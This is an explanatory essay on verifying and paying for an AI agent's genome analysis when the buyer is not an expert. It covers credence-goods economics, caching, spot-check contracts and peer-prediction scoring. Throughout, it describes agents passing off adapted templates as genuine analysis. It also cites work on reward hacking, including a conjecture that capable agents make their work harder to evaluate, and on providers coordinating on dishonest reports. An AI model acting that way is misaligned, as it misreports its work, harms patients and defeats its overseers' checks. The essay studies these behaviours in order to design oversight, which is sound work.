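# How to check and pay for an agent's expert work when the buyer is not an expert

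## Why a buyer cannot tell a genuine analysis from an adapted template

Buyers of expert work often cannot judge its quality, even after using it. Economists call such work a credence good. A driver rarely knows whether the gearbox needed replacing, and a clinic that orders an analysis of a patient's genome rarely knows whether the seller actually did the analysis. The practical problem is to find payments, tests and records that make the seller do the work anyway.

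Suppose a clinic sends a patient's genome file to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that chooses and runs other software on its own. The agent returns a fluent report the same afternoon. The report lists no inherited risk of cancer or heart disease, two drugs to prescribe with care, and a page of references. The agent may have analysed the file, or it may have taken an earlier patient's report and changed the name, the date and a few sentences. The clinic's doctors would have trouble telling which, because most clinicians lack formal training in genomics, according to *From variants to answers*, a review of genetic counselling.

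The buyer, here the clinic, is the person or institution that commissions the work and lacks the expertise to judge it. The provider is the person, firm or AI agent that the buyer pays to do the work. Work is genuine if the provider derived the result from the buyer's data by the steps it claims to have used. In template reuse, the provider lightly adapts a stored or generic result and presents it as derived from that data.

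### What the analysis involves

A genome file usually lists variants, the places where the patient's DNA differs from a reference genome. Nearly all of them are harmless. *Vibe Medicine* (2026) describes interpretation as a series of steps. Software opens the file, checks its quality, and looks up each variant in ClinVar, a public archive of clinical judgements on variants, and in gnomAD, which records how common a variant is across more than 140,000 people. A person or program then has to classify the remaining variants as harmful, harmless or uncertain.

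Some jobs start earlier, with the raw output of the sequencing machine. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) outlines an agent that receives this data for a patient and both parents. The agent chooses the programs, rebuilds an index file when one of them reports an error, and runs two variant-finding programs as a cross-check. It then picks out variants found in the patient but in neither parent and gives a ranked list to a human reviewer.

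*Comprehensive pharmacogenomics profiling of the Serbian population* used PharmCAT, a program that turns a patient's variants in 18 genes into drug advice. It works out which named version of each gene the patient carries, infers how the patient's body will respond to certain drugs, and prints the prescribing recommendation for that type of response. Only the genetic data is specific to the patient. Two people with the same gene versions should get the same recommendation, word for word, and the paragraph explaining what a gene does can be the same for everybody.

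Identical passages in two patients' reports don't show whether the agent analyzed the data or adapted a template. In a genuine analysis, the agent chooses each passage based on the patient's data, so a different variant in the file would have led to a different report. The clinic can't check this because it has only one file and one report.

### Genuine, right and suitable

Three questions about the report are easy to confuse: whether the provider worked from this patient's data, whether the result is right, and whether the method was suitable for this patient. A provider can get a wrong result from the patient's data, or a right one without using it.

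| | The result is right | The result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine work** | The provider examines the patient's variants and reports the harmful one | The provider examines the variants and misjudges one |
| **Template reuse** | "Nothing found" goes to a patient who has nothing to find | "Nothing found" goes to a patient with a harmful variant |

Genuine work often reaches a wrong conclusion. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 45 genomics professionals with three to ten years of experience analysed real cases and an expert panel judged their conclusions. Working without AI, the professionals reached a substantially correct conclusion in 22.2% of assessments when classifying a variant criterion by criterion, 28.9% for rare disease and 31.1% for cancer treatment decisions. Nobody suggests that they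 skipped the work. The evidence itself can mislead. In one case from the same project, a ClinVar entry on one variant cited a family that actually carried a different variant in the same gene. An analyst who trusted the entry would have worked honestly from the patient's data and still counted evidence that did not apply.

Even a method applied faithfully to the right file may not suit the patient. *Population-scale genomic medicine with the Hong Kong Genome Project* (Ying, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a gene list based on European ancestries would have missed 38 clinically important genes in the Chinese population. Corpas and colleagues expect agents to make this mistake by default, because the easiest tools and reference data to find are mostly European.

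The file can also be unsuitable because it normally lists only differences, so a missing position may mean either that the patient has the ordinary version there or that the machine never read that spot. PharmCAT's *VCF Requirements* therefore specify that every relevant position should appear in the file, and the program treats an absent one as unread. Software that filled the gaps with "normal" would still be running a real analysis of the patient's data, but a normal result at those positions would be very weak evidence that the patient has the ordinary version.

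### Why paying for correct results does not settle the matter

Paying only for results that turn out right, regardless of how the provider works, can still reward a provider that does no analysis. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 patients have an actionable finding, meaning a harmful variant linked to a disease that doctors can treat or prevent. A provider that sends all 1,000 the same stored "all normal" report is right 950 times, but it misses all 50 patients the test was meant to identify.

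If anything, the 5% is too high. Suvorova, Monakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Carrier Frequencies of Medically Actionable Pathogenic Variants in the Russian Population*, found actionable variants in 2.76% of 42,826 generally healthy volunteers, and cite rates between 2% and 5% from comparable projects. Ying and colleagues found 3.73% in Hong Kong. *ACMG-Recommended Actionable Secondary Findings from 1600 Clinical Exomes* reports them in 86 of 1,600 patients in Türkiye, or 5.4%. At the Russian rate, the stored report would be right about 972 times in 1,000.

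Suppose the clinic pays £200 for each correct report and nothing for a wrong one, and that a genuine analysis costs the provider £40 and is right 99% of the time. Genuine work then earns £158 per patient on average (99% of £200, less the £40). The template, which is right 95% of the time, costs almost nothing and earns about £190. The four-point gain in accuracy covers the £40 only if the clinic pays at least £1,000 per report, 25 times what the work costs. If the genuine analysis is right no more than 95% of the time, no price is high enough. The professionals in Zheng and colleagues' study scored far below 95%, but their tasks required much more than a yes or no, so the percentages do not carry over directly.

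The clinic could pay extra for reports that find something. This removes the appeal of reporting "all normal" but makes false alarms profitable, unless someone can confirm each finding. All these schemes also assume that the clinic eventually learns which reports were right, but a patient with an undetected cancer variant may fall ill fifteen years later, or never.

The accuracy of a stock answer depends on the question. Among 2,227 Hong Kong patients with a suspected genetic disease, Ying and colleagues reached a diagnosis in 24.8%, so a stock answer of "no diagnosis" would be wrong for about one patient in four. A stock answer of "no findings" on drug response would be wrong for almost everyone, because nearly all participants had at least one result that could change a prescription. This suggests that a careful cheat would run the automated drug analysis properly and paste in the disease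 section, where stock text is usually right and real review is slow. The report would then contain true, checkable facts about the patient.

### What reuse saves

Providers reuse earlier work because it is cheaper, and doing so is usually not dishonest. How much they save and what they risk depend on what they store.

The most innocent form of reuse is prompt caching. An agent sends its language model the same long preamble of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, and the company that runs the model can store the result of processing that preamble and reuse it. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), this cuts the price of the repeated text to roughly a tenth. The model still processes everything new, including the patient's data.

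A provider can also store the plan. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes the sequence of steps from a finished task, strips out names and numbers, and keeps the outline. When a similar task arrives, a small, cheap model adapts the outline to it, and the agent carries out the steps on the new data. Costs fell by 50.31% on average, while the agents kept 96.61% of the accuracy they had without caching. On GAIA, a set of test tasks for general-purpose assistants, one agent's bill dropped from $69.02 to $16.27 and its accuracy from 37.58% to 36.97%. *SemanticALLI* (2026) reports a similar result for a data-analysis agent that stored its intermediate reasoning and then needed only about 21% of the model calls at one step.

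Storing the answer itself saves the most time but is also the most prone to error. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (Merchant, Bhure and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about industrial equipment. When the system matched a question to an earlier one, it returned the old answer about 30 times faster than it could have worked out a new one. It reused an old answer for 36 of 80 test questions, but 9 of those 36 needed a new one. The errors were concentrated in questions that differ only in the machine or sensor they name. For example, the matching software can treat a question about "Chiller 6" as the same as an otherwise identical question about "Chiller 9".

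Patients A and B are in the same position as Chillers 6 and 9. The genome case may be even worse, because the clinic can send the same request ("interpret the attached file") for every patient and change only the attachment. A cache that matches only the request's text would return patient A's report for patient B, even if nobody intended fraud. Software faults can also produce a report that doesn't reflect the patient's data. Corpas and colleagues mention a genomics tool, since repaired, that returned "all-normal" results for an empty file.

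For a provider that employs people, saving labour is probably the bigger temptation. *PathOS*, a 2017 description of a cancer laboratory's reporting software, put the time to gather evidence on one new variant at half an hour to five hours. *Balancing automation and expertise*, on genes that cause lupus, estimated the review time for a whole cohort. At an assumed five minutes per variant, an analyst would need 699 hours to review 8,391 variants. An AI-made shortlist of 2,906 reduced that estimate to 242 hours. Reviewing the full set by hand, at 10 to 15 minutes per variant, would take 1,399 to 2,098 hours. These times are assumed rather than measured, but they show roughly how much work a provider avoids by skipping the review.

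### When reuse is good practice

A laboratory that researched every variant from scratch for every patient would be slow and probably less consistent. The *PathOS* laboratory first matched a patient's variants against its own store of interpreted ones. *Inter‐lab concordance of variant classifications establishes clinical validity of expanded carrier screening* explains that this works because each new patient brings fewer unseen variants as a laboratory tests more people, so it can interpret the common ones in advance. *Findings from precision oncology in the clinic* reports that new variants became scarcer over time in most kinds of test, but their number kept increasing in tests of tumours. A provider that relied on its store for tumour tests would have left out more and more variants.

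Zheng and colleagues' agent, ClinGeX, consists largely of reusable parts. It uses 105 "skills", which are written procedures for single operations such as consulting a guideline or querying a database. Experts selected the skills, and the developers tested them. The professionals who used ClinGeX reached a correct conclusion in 51.1% to 64.4% of assessments, roughly double their unaided rate, and the median time they reported for a variant case fell from 60 minutes to 15.

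The clinic cannot identify template reuse by a provider's speed, its low price, or the similarity of its reports. Good providers also work quickly and charge little, largely because they too reuse stored interpretations, and their reports are similar as well. Reusing a stored interpretation of a variant is legitimate when the provider has found that variant in this patient's file and says that it looked the meaning up, but the same paragraph is a template when the provider never opened the file.

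### The checker can skip the work too

The clinic can pay or assign a checker, either a human specialist or a second AI system, to judge the provider's work. But the clinic cannot judge the checker's work any better than it can judge the provider's.

If 95 reports in 100 are right, a checker who approves all of them unread is right 95 times. To do better, the checker has to open the patient's file, repeat at least some of the look-ups and weigh the evidence, which takes much of the work that went into the original analysis. Corpas and colleagues observe that agents make analyses easier to produce but not easier to evaluate, and already produce them far faster than people can review them. Giving the checker an ordinary chatbot may not help. In Zheng and colleagues' study, professionals who worked with the general-purpose model DeepSeek did worse than those without AI in two of the three tasks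 (15.6% against 22.2% for variants, 20.0% against 31.1% for cancer decisions) and only slightly better in the third.

The clinic needs an incentive-compatible arrangement, meaning one in which honest work and honest reporting are each party's best choice given how the others behave. The provider's and the checker's choices depend on each other. A provider that expects every report to pass has no reason to open the file, and a checker who has never found a fault has little reason to keep looking.

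## Contract theory: when payment and spot checks make honest work worthwhile

We first consider the provider alone, which is simplest, and treat the checker as an instrument with a known error rate. Economists have studied this half of the problem for more than fifty years, mostly with doctors and car mechanics in mind.

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods", extending an older classification in which buyers can judge a search good, such as clothing, before they pay, and an experience good, such as wine, after they consume it. In the paper's model, the expert weighs the profit from one more unnecessary service against the risk that the customer goes elsewhere, and cheats up to the point where the two balance.

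### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) unifies the later literature in one small model. A customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. The expert diagnoses it and provides either a cheap treatment, which cures only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which cures both. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a major problem. Overtreatment means giving the expensive one for a minor problem. Overcharging means charging for the expensive treatment when the customer needed and got the cheap one. Customers notice only undertreatment, because it leaves the problem unsolved, as when a car still doesn't run after a repair.

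Reusing a template only overcharges a patient who has no harmful variant, but it undertreats a patient who has one. The provider doesn't know which it has done because it skipped the work needed to find out.

The model lacks that last feature. Its expert always makes the diagnosis and may then lie about it, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer set hidden diagnostic effort aside in a footnote. This omission matters for a genome report, where the diagnosis is the whole product. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, by Bester and Dahm, allows for an expert who skimps on diagnosis and shows that the ideal outcome is always attainable if diagnosis can be separated from treatment. A clinic that buys only an interpretation has already separated them. But payments in Bester and Dahm's model depend on the customer's view of whether the treatment worked, and a clinic may not be able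 to form that view for fifteen years.

### Liability, verifiability and equal margins

In the 2006 model, experts behave honestly without a regulator if customers are alike, customers stay with the expert who diagnosed them, and at least one of two further conditions holds.

One is liability: the expert can't get away with the cheap treatment when the customer needs the expensive one. Overcharging remains possible, but a single price for both treatments removes the motive, since the expert gains nothing by exaggerating the problem. (Where prices differ, the motive is strong. The language models that played experts under liability in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) overcharged unless their instructions gave them a dislike of inequality.)

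The other condition is verifiability, meaning the customer can see and prove which treatment the expert provided. The expert then cannot overcharge, but may still be tempted to sell whichever treatment earns more. Equal profit margins remove that temptation. If a minor repair costs the garage $20 and a major one $100, prices of $50 and $130 leave $30 either way. This assumes that an expert with nothing to gain from lying tells the truth. Customers can also infer the expert's incentives from the price list, so a garage with unequal margins loses business. When liability and verifiability both hold, the minor repair only needs to earn at least as much as the major one.

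If neither holds, the expert always provides the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Customers keep coming only if the cheap treatment alone is worth the price. If they can't tell whether the expert did anything, the expert does nothing and the market disappears.

The clinic with its genome report is close to that last case. Liability fails because it requires somebody to recognise the bad result while a court can still reach the provider. Dulleck and Kerschbamer are doubtful about liability in medicine, where treatments often fail without anyone being at fault. Verifiability fails because a template and a genuine report are both just text. Even the old advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced parts works only for a customer who can tell what the parts are and whether they came from his car.

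Equal margins can't help on their own. Suppose the clinic pays $200, and a genuine analysis costs the provider $60 while a template costs $5. The provider's margin is $140 on the analysis and $195 on the template. To equalise them, the clinic would have to pay $145 for templates, which it can do only if it can tell a template from a genuine analysis.

Some field evidence suggests that the buyer's expertise matters. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. They later tested liability, verifiability, reputation and competition in a laboratory experiment, *The Economics of Credence Goods*.

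### The spot-check condition

A spot check gives the clinic a little verifiability for a fraction of the reports. How much it needs follows from a short calculation.

Let *w* be the fee, *c* the cost of genuine work and *t* the cost of a template. The clinic checks each report with probability *p*. The checker flags a template with probability *q* and wrongly flags genuine work with probability *f*. After a flag the provider loses the fee and pays a penalty *L* on top. A provider that does the work can expect to earn

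*w* − *c* − *pf*(*w* + *L*),

and a provider that sends a template can expect

*w* − *t* − *pq*(*w* + *L*).

Honest work is therefore at least as profitable when

*p*(*q* − *f*)(*w* + *L*) ≥ *c* − *t*.

The left-hand side is the extra loss a cheat can expect from the checks, and the right-hand side is the money saved by cheating, here $55. Suppose a good checker flags 90% of templates and 5% of genuine reports. If the provider risks only its $200 fee, the clinic must check 55 ÷ (0.85 × 200), or about 32%, of reports. Adding a $1,000 penalty to the lost fee lowers this to about 5%.

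Now suppose that the checker struggles with variant files and catches only one template in four.

| Templates flagged (*q*) | Genuine work flagged (*f*) | Penalty (*L*) | Share of reports to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | none | 32% |
| 90% | 5% | $1,000 | 5% |
| 25% | 5% | none | 138%, so impossible |
| 25% | 5% | $1,000 | 23% |

With the weak checker and no penalty, a template earns more than genuine work even if the clinic checks every report: $145 on average, compared with $130.

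The clinic's lack of expertise appears in the formula as a small gap between *q* and *f*. A checker who flags half of all reports at random catches half the templates, but doesn't deter anyone from using them, because honest reports are flagged just as often.

Other models give much the same ratio. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a company that may secretly answer a client's requests with a cheaper AI model. The smallest sum the client must put at stake is the provider's cost saving divided by a standard measure of how well the evidence separates good service from bad. When every report gets one yes-or-no verdict, that measure is exactly *q* − *f*. The condition in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) is stricter because a cheat there can gain the full value of an approval that an honest applicant would not get. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance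 Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows that any finite penalty eventually fails as the chance of detection shrinks towards zero.

Checking for signs that the provider opened the file could work much better than checking whether the report is correct, even with a less skilled checker. At the error rates assumed earlier, 5% for a stock "all normal" report and 1% for a genuine analysis, a judge who caught every error would fail stock reports only four percentage points more often than genuine ones. To make genuine analysis worthwhile, the provider would need to have $1,375 at stake on each report, even if the judge examined them all.

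The condition also has to hold for every shortcut, and total fabrication may be the easiest to deter. The hardest to deter is the shortcut that saves the most money relative to its risk of detection. For example, an agent who runs the drug analysis but pastes in the disease section might spend $20. That saves only $40, but the good checker might flag only 30% of such reports. With no penalty, the clinic must then check 80% of reports instead of 32%.

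### Providers who cannot pay

In theory, a penalty of $1 million would let the clinic check only about one report in 15,000, but a small firm would go bankrupt before paying that much. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the penalty has to fall on whoever operates it.

Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024), in *Contracts with Inspections*, describe the reverse of this trick, where the buyer almost never inspects and pays an enormous fee only when it does. They dismiss it as trivial and impractical. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, prove that because of this trick, a buyer who pays for random checks has no best contract, since checking a little less often and scaling up the payments is always slightly cheaper. One of their remedies is a rule that an inspection can only lower the payment.

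Ezra and colleagues impose a similar limit. The buyer commits to a fee and a check rate, and the only penalty is withholding the fee. Random checks still help. In a simplified version of their example, a success is worth $1 to the buyer. Careful work costs the agent 35 cents and always succeeds, while sloppy work costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time. Without inspection, the buyer has to offer 50 cents per success to make careful work worthwhile for the agent. If the buyer inspects with probability 3/7, at 10 cents per inspection, a fee of 35 cents is enough, and the buyer keeps about 61 cents instead of 50. Inspecting every time would leave the buyer 55 cents.

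Inspection can also cost so much that the buyer gains nothing from the work. Saig and colleagues give a case in which a job costs 1 to do, yields 2 and costs 1 to inspect. Only inspection reveals whether the provider did the job, so the buyer ends up with zero. More generally, they propose starting with a cheap check and paying for a close inspection only when the result warrants it. In a test on question-answering data, the best contract of this kind had people judge only the short answers, and it was worth 14% more to the buyer than the best contract without a second stage.

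*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) assigns a separate audit probability to each kind of report and adjusts those probabilities to the mix of reports received. A clinic could similarly check more of a provider's "nothing found" reports if the provider found actionable variants in far fewer than the roughly 3% of patients typical of general populations. It would need many patients to spot a shortfall, because an honest provider would find no actionable variant among a hundred patients about one time in twenty.

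### Buyers who stop checking

The spot-check condition assumes that the clinic carries out the checks it announced. But checks cost money, and when they deter cheating they find almost nothing, so the provider can foresee that the clinic will be tempted to stop checking.

In the standard inspection game, where the buyer can't commit, the provider cheats just often enough that checking breaks even, and the buyer checks just often enough that the provider gains nothing by cheating. If a check costs $30, catches 90% of templates and never flags genuine work, and the clinic saves its $200 fee on each template it catches, checking breaks even when one report in six is a template. If a regulator then adds a $1,000 fine for each template caught, the clinic cuts its checking from about 31% of reports to 5%, and one report in six is still a template.

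Economists call this the paradox of penalties, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies it to AI oversight. A larger penalty reduces auditing, while the rate of honest work depends only on what the auditor stands to gain. If the clinic collects the fine, templates fall to about 3% of reports, but the clinic then makes money from accusations. It could instead hand the checking to someone paid separately, which restores the commitment but makes collusion possible.

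A long relationship gives the buyer other ways to encourage honest work. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies an employee on a fixed wage who must put in effort to learn the facts before each decision and who favours one of the two possible answers. The paper's example is a visa officer, and a provider that prefers to report "nothing found" is in a similar position. The employer can verify the work at a cost, lighten the workload or fire the employee. In the best arrangement for the employer, the employer verifies less often each time a check confirms that the employee complied. The employer also gains by eventually letting a proven employee slack off, because the prospect of this reduces the need for earlier checks. If the employee's bias is strong, however, a long run of unverified decisions in the favoured direction can end in dismissal even if every one was honest. These results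 depend on verification that shows for certain whether the employee did the work, and the clinic has no such verification.

### Wrongful accusations and reputation

Some penalties fall on honest providers. At the lowest level of checking that deters templates, a provider that does all the work still expects to lose *f*(*c* − *t*) ÷ (*q* − *f*) per report, whether the buyer relies more on frequent checks or on heavy penalties. This loss is about $3 with the good checker and about $14 with the checker who catches one template in four. If that weak checker also flagged 20% of genuine reports, the loss would be $220, which is more than the $140 the job earns. Honest firms would then decline the job unless the fee rose to $280, but dishonest firms might still take it.

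If the clinic treats mistakes as evidence of cheating, it will quite likely often flag honest work. In Zheng and colleagues' study, genomics professionals working without AI reached a correct conclusion in fewer than a third of assessments, so they would fail such a check most of the time.

Velasevic and colleagues let the buyer cap the chance of denying payment to a provider that delivered what it promised, but a tighter cap requires a larger sum at stake. Their main concern is that clients can leave whenever they like, which makes some sensible-looking contracts fail. If the clinic pays only when every report passes, and it leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and may as well do the cheap work. They solve this by having the client pay a fixed sum if the record when it leaves is at least as likely under good service as under bad.

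A buyer's threat to leave can also act as a penalty. A provider that expects ten more orders at $140 profit each has $1,400 to lose, and with the good checker the clinic would need to check only about 4% of reports. This works only if flags are public or the same clinic keeps buying. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, citing work on "bad reputation", note that reputation can also backfire. A mechanic who fears being seen as someone who replaces engines needlessly may refuse to replace a broken one. Similarly, a genome provider under suspicion might leave out an unusual finding that a weak checker would query.

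### When AI does the work

The provider may be a person who hands the file to an AI system. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The employer sees outcomes but doesn't control which option the worker chooses. Because the worker's payoff is linear in how much they delegate, they delegate either everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in checking ability can switch a worker from one option to another.

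A better AI system can leave the employer worse off. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the gap between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Suppose the worker is poor at checking, and doing the task takes effort that the worker values at 1 unit. Delegating without checking would save that unit but lose 1.4 in expected success, so the worker does the task. If the AI improves to 70%, the expected loss falls to 0.7 and the worker delegates. The employer then loses 1.3 units in expected success and gains only 0.3 from the saved effort, which it values at 30% of what the worker does, so it ends up 1 unit worse off. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding checks directly narrows the range of cases in which this happens, if the employer can observe the checking.

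They also fit the model to one clinician's reading of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone matched the expert labels in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5%. They estimate that the clinician spent most of the assisted time checking and caught about 9% of the AI's errors. They offer this as an illustration, and one clinician is weak evidence. If a checker caught templates at that rate and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine reports, the provider would need to have nearly $1,300 at stake on every report, and the clinic would need to check them all.

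Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that checks will cover less and less of what agents do. Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluation without doing what the evaluator wanted. They prove that when an evaluation measures only some of the work's many qualities, an agent that responds to the evaluation puts too little effort into the rest. For example, an agent writing a genome report could polish the prose and tidy the reference list but review the variants carelessly.

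Their second proof concerns the tools an agent can use. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. The number of things to check therefore grows with the square of the number of tools, and the share an evaluator can check falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast. How quickly it falls depends on how many pairs interact. For example, an agent might have 105 tools, as many as ClinGeX has skills, and its evaluator might have the budget for three checks per tool. Those checks would cover at most 6% of what needs checking if all pairs interact, but might cover as much as 48% if one pair in ten does.

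Support is weaker for the claim that coverage also falls as the agent becomes more capable. Wang and Huang assume this, reasoning that more complex work is harder to assess. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that an agent above some level of ability will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate.

Their proofs also assume that the same qualities go unmeasured every time. If a checker instead redoes steps picked at random, the agent can't safely neglect any part of the work. Lower coverage makes the checker less likely to pick a neglected step, so the agent must have more at stake. If false flags are rare, an agent facing 6% coverage must stand to lose about eight times as much as one facing 48%.

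## Scoring reports against one another without knowing the answer

Spot checks deter providers from submitting templates only if the checker can recognise them. A clinic without such a checker can still send the same genome to two providers and compare their reports. Peer prediction bases pay on that comparison. Each provider earns more the better its report predicts the other's, and nobody has to know the right answer to score them.

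### Paying for a forecast instead of a match

The obvious scheme pays both providers whenever they agree, but it discourages them from reporting anything rare. Suppose that 5% of patients have an actionable variant and that each provider is right 90% of the time. Most positive results will then be false alarms, so when one provider gets a positive result, there is a 64% chance that the other will report "normal". The first provider is therefore more likely to be paid if it reports "normal" too.

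*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) named peer prediction and offered a way around this problem. The buyer uses each report to forecast the other, then pays the reporter according to the forecast's accuracy. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they state what they really believe. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

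In their example, raters review a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of raters and a bad one pleases 45%. A displeased rater still thinks the next rater has a 54% chance of being pleased, so paying her for matching the next rater's report would tempt her to lie. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest report commits her to the 54% forecast she believes, and her expected score is 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46, or about −0.69. Claiming to be pleased would commit her to a 71% forecast, which she thinks is too high, and lower her expected score to about −0.75. The buyer does this arithmetic for her.

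The buyer can add a constant to the payments to make them positive and scale them up to cover the cost of effort. The buyer needs to pay for effort because agents may otherwise submit reports without doing the work. At the news site Slashdot, where users earned points for moderating comments, staff noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments.

### What an honest equilibrium promises

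The calculation assumes that the buyer and the raters hold the same beliefs about how reports correlate. For the clinic, that means knowing how common actionable variants are and how often providers err. One provider's finding must also change the odds of what the other will report, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. This condition rarely fails by accident, but a badly designed score can violate it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attempt to reward honest grading with a score that was, by construction, independent of what the grader had seen. The project's internal reviewer rejected it because a grader who gave everybody the same mark would do at least as well as an honest one.

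When the assumptions hold, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that a rater who expects the others to work and report honestly does best by doing the same. This result doesn't cover what she should do if she expects them to cheat. If every rater in the product example claimed to be pleased, each would score about −0.34, which is higher than the −0.63 average for honest raters, who also have to try the product first.

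People can find these better-paid equilibria. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews the first experiment on peer prediction, run in 2014 with workers hired online. The researchers explained the payment rule and showed the workers what each combination of reports would earn. The workers quickly coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, and were less honest than people who had no incentive to be truthful. Telling the truth took no effort in this experiment, so it was an easier test than a genome analysis would be. But *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites three experiments in which people did report truthfully. Researchers have since tried peer prediction on language models too.

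### Asking for predictions, or using many patients

The clinic may not know how reports correlate. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) distinguishes two ways to handle this, asking the raters or giving them many similar tasks.

In Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), each rater gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The scoring favours answers that turn out more common than predicted. Suppose that half of all patients have an actionable variant, and that many providers, each right 90% of the time, examine a patient who has one. The 90% who report it expect 82% of the others to do the same, while the 10% who miss it expect only 18% to report a variant. The average prediction is therefore about 76%, which is less than the 90% who actually report the variant, so the scoring favours the true answer.

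Honest reporting is the best-paid equilibrium here, but only as the number of people answering each question grows without limit. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, consider it infeasible to collect that many answers when each one costs money. They also note that honesty loses this advantage in a later version for small groups, because raters who all give the same answer earn the maximum. A clinic that buys two reports per genome therefore needs a different method.

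Dasgupta and Ghosh use many tasks instead. A provider earns a point for agreeing with the other provider on the same patient, and loses the amount of agreement expected from their answers on different patients. In the simplest version, the clinic compares one provider's report on patient B with the other's report on patient C, and deducts a point if they match.

Take two providers who classify many genomes as actionable or normal. Half the patients are actionable, and each provider is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. On the same patient they agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which makes 0.82. On different patients, each says "actionable" half the time regardless of the other, so they agree with probability 0.50. The expected score is

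0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

Two providers who always answer "normal" agree on every patient, but their answers also match when compared across different patients, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Providers who toss coins also score zero on average. If genuine work costs $55 more than a template, as in the earlier example, paying about $172 per point makes genuine work worthwhile for a provider whose partner is honest.

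No equilibrium pays more than honesty in Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, but *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that a dishonest one pays the same. If both providers swap the labels, reporting every actionable patient as normal and every normal patient as actionable, they also score 0.32. The swap is at least easy to notice, because it would make healthy patients look ill.

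Rare findings are a bigger problem. If only 5% of patients are actionable, two honest providers score about 0.06, because they would agree on most patients anyway. The clinic would then have to pay about $900 per point, and a provider's income would depend heavily on luck unless the clinic averaged over many patients.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the method to reports with more than two possible answers, such as harmful, uncertain and harmless. It gives credit for any pair of answers that occur together more often than chance, so "uncertain" from one provider and "harmful" from the other might count as agreement. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the buyer needs to know only which pairs are positively correlated. But if two answers have the same pattern of correlations, a provider can substitute one for the other without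 lowering its expected score.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) extends the idea to rankings, which would suit an agent that returns a ranked list of suspect variants. A rater's pay rises with the number of pairs of items she puts in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. Under a broad class of models, an honest ranking gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as any other ranking, so the result holds whatever her attitude to risk.

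### When both providers read the questionnaire

Dasgupta and Ghosh model a rater who makes no effort as someone tossing a coin. A lazy provider can often guess better than that, because most patients fill in a questionnaire about their health and family, which takes only a minute to read. Undercover buyers have caught sellers of genetic tests whose reports echoed the buyers' answers.

Suppose both providers answer "actionable" whenever the patient mentions a family history of disease, and half of the patients do. Their answers always match for the same patient, and match half the time for different patients. They therefore score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, more than the 0.32 that honest providers score, even if family history is unrelated to the variants.

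To see whether either provider would want to switch methods, suppose the questionnaire is right for 60% of patients. The table shows one provider's expected score for each combination of methods.

| This provider | Other analyses the genome | Other uses the questionnaire | Other always says "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses the genome | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Uses the questionnaire | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0 |
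| Always says "normal" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the buyer pays $300 per point, and analyzing the genome costs a provider $60 per patient while using only the questionnaire costs $5. Two honest providers make $36 each per patient, while two that use the questionnaire make $145 each. Honest work is still an equilibrium, since a provider with an honest partner would make only $19 by switching to the questionnaire. But once both use the questionnaire, a provider that switched back to the genome would make a loss of $36 per patient. Raising the pay makes the questionnaire even more attractive, because each extra dollar per point adds 50 cents per patient to a provider's earnings when both use the questionnaire and only 32 cents when both are honest.

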